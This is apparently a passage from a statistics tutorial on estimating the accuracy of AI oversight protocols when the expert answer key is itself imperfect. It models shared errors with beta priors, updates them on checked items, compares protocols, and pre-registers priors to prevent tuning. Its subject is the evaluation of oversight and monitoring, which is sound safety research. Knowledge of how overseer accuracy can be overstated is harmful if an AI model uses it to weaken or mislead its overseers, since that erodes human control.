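The simplest way to combine answers is to average the respondents' distributions, weighting them equally unless test questions justify different weights. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that judged correlations became more accurate as they added experts or methods. Werner and colleagues report that in the same study, averaging only the best performers reduced the error considerably further. Respondents should answer privately before any discussion, because a confident colleague can sway a group. Readers who want a more formal procedure can consult *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, in which Soares, Colson and colleagues compare five established protocols for health-care decisions.

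Suppose four people give best estimates of 55, 65, 75 and 85 out of 100, each with a standard deviation of about 8. The combined distribution has a mean of 70. Its variance is the variance between people's estimates plus the average variance within each person's answer, or 125 + 64 = 189, so its standard deviation is about 14.

Treating the four answers as independent measurements of the same thing would be a serious mistake, because it would reduce the standard deviation to 8/√4, or 4, and make the prior look as strong as data on 130 expert errors. Four people who have read the same papers do not supply that much information. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) found less dependence among experts' judgements than might be expected, but they caution that more sensitive measures might reveal more. The respondents' disagreement is also evidence that nobody knows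 q to within 4 points.

### Discounting borrowed evidence

Published studies can replace some of this opinion, but they involve different judges and tasks. If an earlier project found 70 shared errors among 100 expert errors, an analyst who uses those counts at full weight assumes that q is the same in the new setting. The analyst can instead give each borrowed error a smaller weight, for example one tenth, so that the earlier project counts as seven shared errors among ten. Statisticians call the result a power prior.

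The prior's weight can be based on how much q varies between settings. A beta distribution, the usual choice for an unknown proportion, carries the weight of m(1 − m)/s² − 1 observations, where m is its mean and s its standard deviation. In the earlier table of evidence on judges who worked separately, the midpoints of the four ranges for q have a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. A prior with that spread is worth about nine observed expert errors, however many items the studies contained. Four rough midpoints are too few to fix the number precisely, but they suggest that borrowed evidence should count for about ten errors rather than hundreds.

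The analyst also has to avoid counting a study twice. If the respondents read the physician data before answering, their answers already reflect it, and adding it again as borrowed counts would make the prior too narrow.

Li and Liu (2019), in *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods*, came close to concluding that literature should always replace opinion as the source of priors. They studied two tuberculosis tests in 637 patients in Nanjing, taking one set of priors from published studies and another from four experienced physicians. The physicians answered questions about how each test performs, including how one performs given the other's result. The hospital's discharge diagnoses put prevalence at 83%. A model that assumed independent errors estimated it at 64% with the literature priors and 53% with the physicians' priors.

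The model based on the literature did better, but it was still 19 points off. Both models assumed independence, so the comparison doesn't show how well the physicians judged dependence. Li and Liu also observe that a covariance is very hard to get from experts or the literature because nobody uses one in practice, while physicians can answer conditional questions more easily. That supports asking for q. Published or measured values are probably a better source for the expert's own error rate.

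### Fitting a distribution

The two parameters of a beta distribution behave like counts of past observations. The four respondents' combined answers had a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.137, which the formula above shows is equivalent to about ten observations. Splitting those ten 70 to 30 gives Beta(7, 3). The analyst then holds the same belief about q as someone who started with no opinion and saw the overseer repeat seven of ten expert errors. The central 95% range of this prior runs from 0.40 to 0.93.

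A mean of 0.7 suits labels from experts who could consult the overseer's own assistant. For experts who never saw AI output, Beta(5, 5) is a better starting point. It is centred on 0.5, and its 95% range of 0.21 to 0.79 nearly matches the 0.2 to 0.8 suggested by studies of judges who worked separately.

The overseer's accuracy is g + e(1 − 2q), as derived earlier, which here becomes 0.94 − 0.2q. If q follows Beta(7, 3), the mean accuracy is 0.80 and the 95% range is 0.755 to 0.86. Assuming independent errors gives 0.925, well above that range.

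If the team needs sensitivity and specificity, it should ask for q separately for missed flaws (q_F) and false flags (q_S). Let B be the share of items that both judges flag. To find the flawed items that the overseer caught, the analyst subtracts the sound items that both wrongly flagged and adds the flaws that only the expert missed:

S₂ = [B − (1 − π)(1 − C₁)q_S + π(1 − S₁)(1 − q_F)] / π.

In the running example, with both values at 0.7, the overseer's sensitivity is (0.42 − 0.035 + 0.015)/0.5 = 0.80. If the overseer repeated only 20% of the false flags, it would be 0.85. The formula for specificity swaps the roles of the two classes. Both formulas need the prevalence and the expert's sensitivity and specificity, so an analyst who is unsure of those must give them priors too and fit the whole model by simulation.

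### Simulating the tables the prior implies

Before looking at the real results, the analyst should generate data sets from the prior and see whether they look reasonable. Dendukuri and Joseph's simulation check covered only test accuracy. For an oversight experiment, simulating the two-by-two tables is also worthwhile, because problems often arise from how separate beliefs combine.

Simulating a table requires one more quantity, the overseer's error rate t on items the expert got right. Suppose an analyst with no opinion about t gives it a uniform prior from 0 to 1. With e at 0.10 and q following Beta(7, 3), the overseer disagrees with the expert on more than half the items in 48% of the simulated tables. That is implausible for a trained overseer, so the analyst should discard the prior. If the analyst uses Beta(3, 17) instead, which has a mean of 15%, most of the simulated agreement rates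 fall between 67% and 94%.

The same exercise can expose contradictions. Someone might believe both that q is about 0.7 and that the overseer is right on 97% of items. But if the expert is wrong on 10% of items, an overseer who repeats 70% of those errors is wrong on at least 7% of items, so its accuracy can't exceed 93%. One of the two beliefs has to change, and it is better to find that out before the results arrive.

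In the running example, the prior on t has little effect once the agreement rate is known. As q goes from 0 to 1, the t needed to produce 84% agreement rises only from 7% to 18%, and Beta(3, 17) has similar density across that range. Strong outside evidence about the overseer's accuracy would have a larger effect. If the team knew that the overseer was right on 80% of items, the agreement rate would imply a q of exactly 0.7.

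It also helps to simulate the planned checks. If the team later finds 30 expert errors, Beta(7, 3) implies a probability of about 97% that the overseer will have repeated between 11 and 29 of them. The people who supplied the prior can say whether that range seems right. If 12 would astonish them, the prior is wider than their actual belief.

### Updating on checked errors

Suppose the team has checked a random sample of 300 items, as described in the previous section, and found 30 expert errors, of which the overseer repeated 18. Updating a beta prior only requires adding the counts to its parameters. The team adds the 18 shared errors to the first parameter and the 12 that the expert made alone to the second, so Beta(7, 3) becomes Beta(25, 15).

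The mean of q falls from 0.70 to 0.625, and its 95% range narrows to 0.47 to 0.77. The overseer's mean accuracy rises to 0.815, with a range of 0.787 to 0.846. The true accuracy in the running example is 0.80. The estimate is higher because the overseer repeats 70% of expert errors overall but repeated slightly fewer in this sample.

If the team instead checked all the disagreements but only some of the agreements, it has to weight the counts, as in the previous section, before adding them.

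The team should also compare the count with what the prior predicted. Under Beta(7, 3), 18 or fewer shared errors would occur about 29% of the time, so a count of 18 does not conflict with the prior. Eight or fewer would occur less than 1% of the time. With a count of eight, the formula would still give a posterior, Beta(15, 25), but averaging a prior and data that differ so much would hide the problem. It would be better to find out whether the respondents misunderstood the question or the checkers missed shared errors.

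### Uncertainty about the expert's error rate

So far we have fixed e at 0.10, but a team will rarely know its exact value. The next table shows how the overseer's accuracy changes with e when agreement is 84%.

| Expert's error rate | Independent errors | q = 0.4 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.925 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 15% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

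Uncertainty about e affects the estimate most under independence, moving it by 11 points. The change is four points when q is 0.7 and would be zero when q is 0.5.

To include uncertainty about e, the analyst draws many pairs of values for e and q from their priors and calculates the accuracy for each pair. Suppose e follows Beta(10, 90), which has a mean of 0.10 and most of its weight between 0.05 and 0.17. Before any checks, the standard deviation of the overseer's accuracy rises from 2.8 to 3.1 points, and the mean stays at 0.80. After the 300 checks, the analyst also knows e more precisely, so its uncertainty adds almost nothing.

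The analyst should drop any pair of e and q values for which the errors made only by the expert would outnumber the disagreements. With 16% disagreement, an expert error rate of 20% is possible only if q is at least 0.2. Drawing e and q independently may also be too optimistic, because an expert with an unexpectedly high error rate may have absorbed more misconceptions, which would raise q as well. A correlation of 0.5 between e and q would lower the mean accuracy by only about 0.4 points.

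The agreement rate has its own sampling error if the 1,000 items are a sample from a larger pool. Including this error widens the final range from 0.787–0.846 to roughly 0.78–0.85.

### Reporting accuracy as a function of q

A single estimate hides how much the result depends on q, so a report should show the whole relationship.

| q | Overseer's accuracy | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | The overseer repeats none of the expert's errors |
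| 0.075 | 0.925 | Independent errors |
| 0.45 | 0.85 | Just meets a requirement of 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.84 | Same as treating the expert as perfect |
| 0.625 | 0.815 | Mean after 30 checked errors |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | Mean of the Beta(7, 3) prior |
| 1 | 0.74 | The overseer repeats every expert error |

The most useful row for a reader making a decision is the one where the decision changes. Suppose a developer will deploy the oversight protocol only if overseers are right on at least 85% of items. The highest acceptable q is (g + e − required accuracy)/(2e), or (0.84 + 0.10 − 0.85)/0.20 = 0.45. The reader then only has to judge whether the overseer repeats at most 45 of every 100 expert errors, without accepting anyone's prior.

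This threshold is not very sensitive to the expert's error rate. It is 0.40 if the expert errs on 5% of items and 0.47 if the expert errs on 15%. It is more sensitive to the agreement rate. The measured rate of 84% has a sampling margin of 2.3 points, which puts the threshold anywhere from 0.34 to 0.56, so the report should give that range as well.

Under the Beta(7, 3) prior, the probability that q is 0.45 or less is 5%, and it falls to about 1% after the 18 shared errors in 30. An analyst who assumed independence would have approved the same protocol by a margin of 7.5 points.

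### Comparing two oversight protocols

Many experiments compare two protocols against the same answer key. If q differs between the protocols, the one with higher agreement can be less accurate. Suppose overseers agree with the expert on 84% of items under protocol A and 82% under protocol B. If q is 0.7 under A and 0.4 under B, their accuracies are 0.84 − 0.04 = 0.80 and 0.82 + 0.02 = 0.84, so B is more accurate by four points.

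Such a difference in q is plausible. Protocol A might show overseers the verdict of an assistant that the experts also used, while B shows only quoted evidence. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, workers who saw the assistant's verdicts made errors that followed the assistant's much more closely than did the errors of workers who saw only evidence.

By the earlier formula for the gain from assistance, a two-point lead disappears once q is 0.1 higher under A than under B. Few experiments could rule out a difference that small without checking many expert errors.

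A team comparing protocols should ask respondents about the difference in q directly, because the two values are related: the same misconceptions and hard items affect overseers under both protocols. Treating the priors as unrelated makes the comparison look more uncertain than it is. Suppose the priors are Beta(7, 3) for A and Beta(4, 6) for B. Leaving aside sampling error in the agreement rates, the probability that B is better is about 84% if the two values are treated as unrelated and about 92% if they correlate at 0.5.

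### Do such priors let analysts choose their answer?

An obvious objection to this approach is that the analyst can get almost any result by changing the prior. With 84% agreement, a developer who needed to pass the 0.85 requirement could choose Beta(4, 6) and report a mean accuracy of 0.86. Collecting more data would not expose the choice. *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies* (Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph, 2010) describes a planned survey of parasitic infection, with two imperfect tests, that aimed for a 95% interval 0.1 wide. Even an infinite sample could not achieve that width, and the narrowest interval a finite sample could give was about 0.3 wide. Those calculations assumed independent errors, and allowing for dependence makes the problem harder.

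Dendukuri and Joseph accept much of this. They describe their method as a mapping from priors to conclusions, and say that any extrapolation from it to the truth involves "a leap of faith". But they attribute this limitation to having only two imperfect tests, not to the Bayesian method. Assuming independence or a perfect expert is also a choice of prior. In the running example, those choices give 0.925 and 0.84, a gap as large as many that a dishonest analyst could produce by adjusting a beta distribution.

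That reply is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Independence is a fixed convention, so an analyst cannot tune it after seeing the data, and readers who know the convention can allow for its bias. A freely chosen prior lacks this protection and may not improve the estimate. Dendukuri and Joseph cite a study by Neath and Samaniego of a simpler case, a single imperfect test, in which many priors brought the estimate closer to the truth but some made it worse, even with unlimited data. By contrast, Dendukuri and colleagues cite a review by Gustafson that concludes that models the data cannot fully determine often outperform simpler ones when the analyst adds even a modest amount of real prior information. A prior on q is therefore worth using when evidence supports it, and the team needs to prevent itself from adjusting it after seeing the data.

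To guard against later adjustments, the team registers a dated record before anyone sees the agreement rate. The record includes the question, who answered it, their individual answers, the weights, the fitted prior and the decision rule. Many projects record less than this. Over a third of the case studies that Werner and colleagues reviewed didn't describe how the researchers had combined their experts' judgements. Registration doesn't stop a team from choosing a favourable prior at the outset, but it lets readers see where the prior came from.

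The team can register several priors to guard against choosing a favourable one. A sceptical prior assumes that the overseer repeats most of the expert's errors, and an optimistic prior assumes that it repeats few. In the next table, each prior has the same weight as ten observed errors, and e and the agreement rate are fixed.

| Prior on q | Mean accuracy before checks | Mean accuracy after 18 of 30 | Probability of at least 0.85, after checks |
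|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, Beta(3, 7) | 0.88 | 0.835 | 17% |
| Blind experts, Beta(5, 5) | 0.84 | 0.825 | 6% |
| Experts with AI access, Beta(7, 3) | 0.80 | 0.815 | 1% |
| Sceptical, Beta(9, 1) | 0.76 | 0.805 | Under 1% |

Before the checks, the optimist and the sceptic are 12 points apart and disagree about whether the protocol meets the requirement. After 30 checked expert errors, they are three points apart and neither expects the protocol to pass. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size because each prior counts as ten observations and the checks bring the total to 40. Collecting 10,000 more unchecked items instead would have left the gap at 12 points.

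The team can also work out in advance which results would lead to the same decision regardless of the prior. If mean accuracy must reach 0.85, the sceptic would approve the protocol with nine or fewer shared errors among 30, and the optimist with 15 or fewer. They would disagree if the count were 10 to 15, and the team would need to check more items. Any other count would give the same decision under every prior in the table. Including these ranges in the registration makes the choice of prior much less contentious, because everyone can see when it would affect the decision.

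An analyst who distrusts all these priors can report just the bounds, 0.74 and 0.94. Computing them requires a value for e, the expert's error rate, but no prior on q. If e could be as high as 15%, the bounds widen to 0.69 and 0.99.

Bounds are enough when the requirement falls outside them. If the expert's error rate is 10%, a protocol that needs only 70% accuracy passes whatever the value of q. Bounds also work well when the expert rarely errs, since an error rate of 2% leaves a range only four points wide. But with an error rate of 10% and a requirement of 85%, the bounds don't settle whether the protocol passes. Whoever decides will then rely on an unstated belief about q, whereas registering a prior at least states that belief so that others can dispute it.
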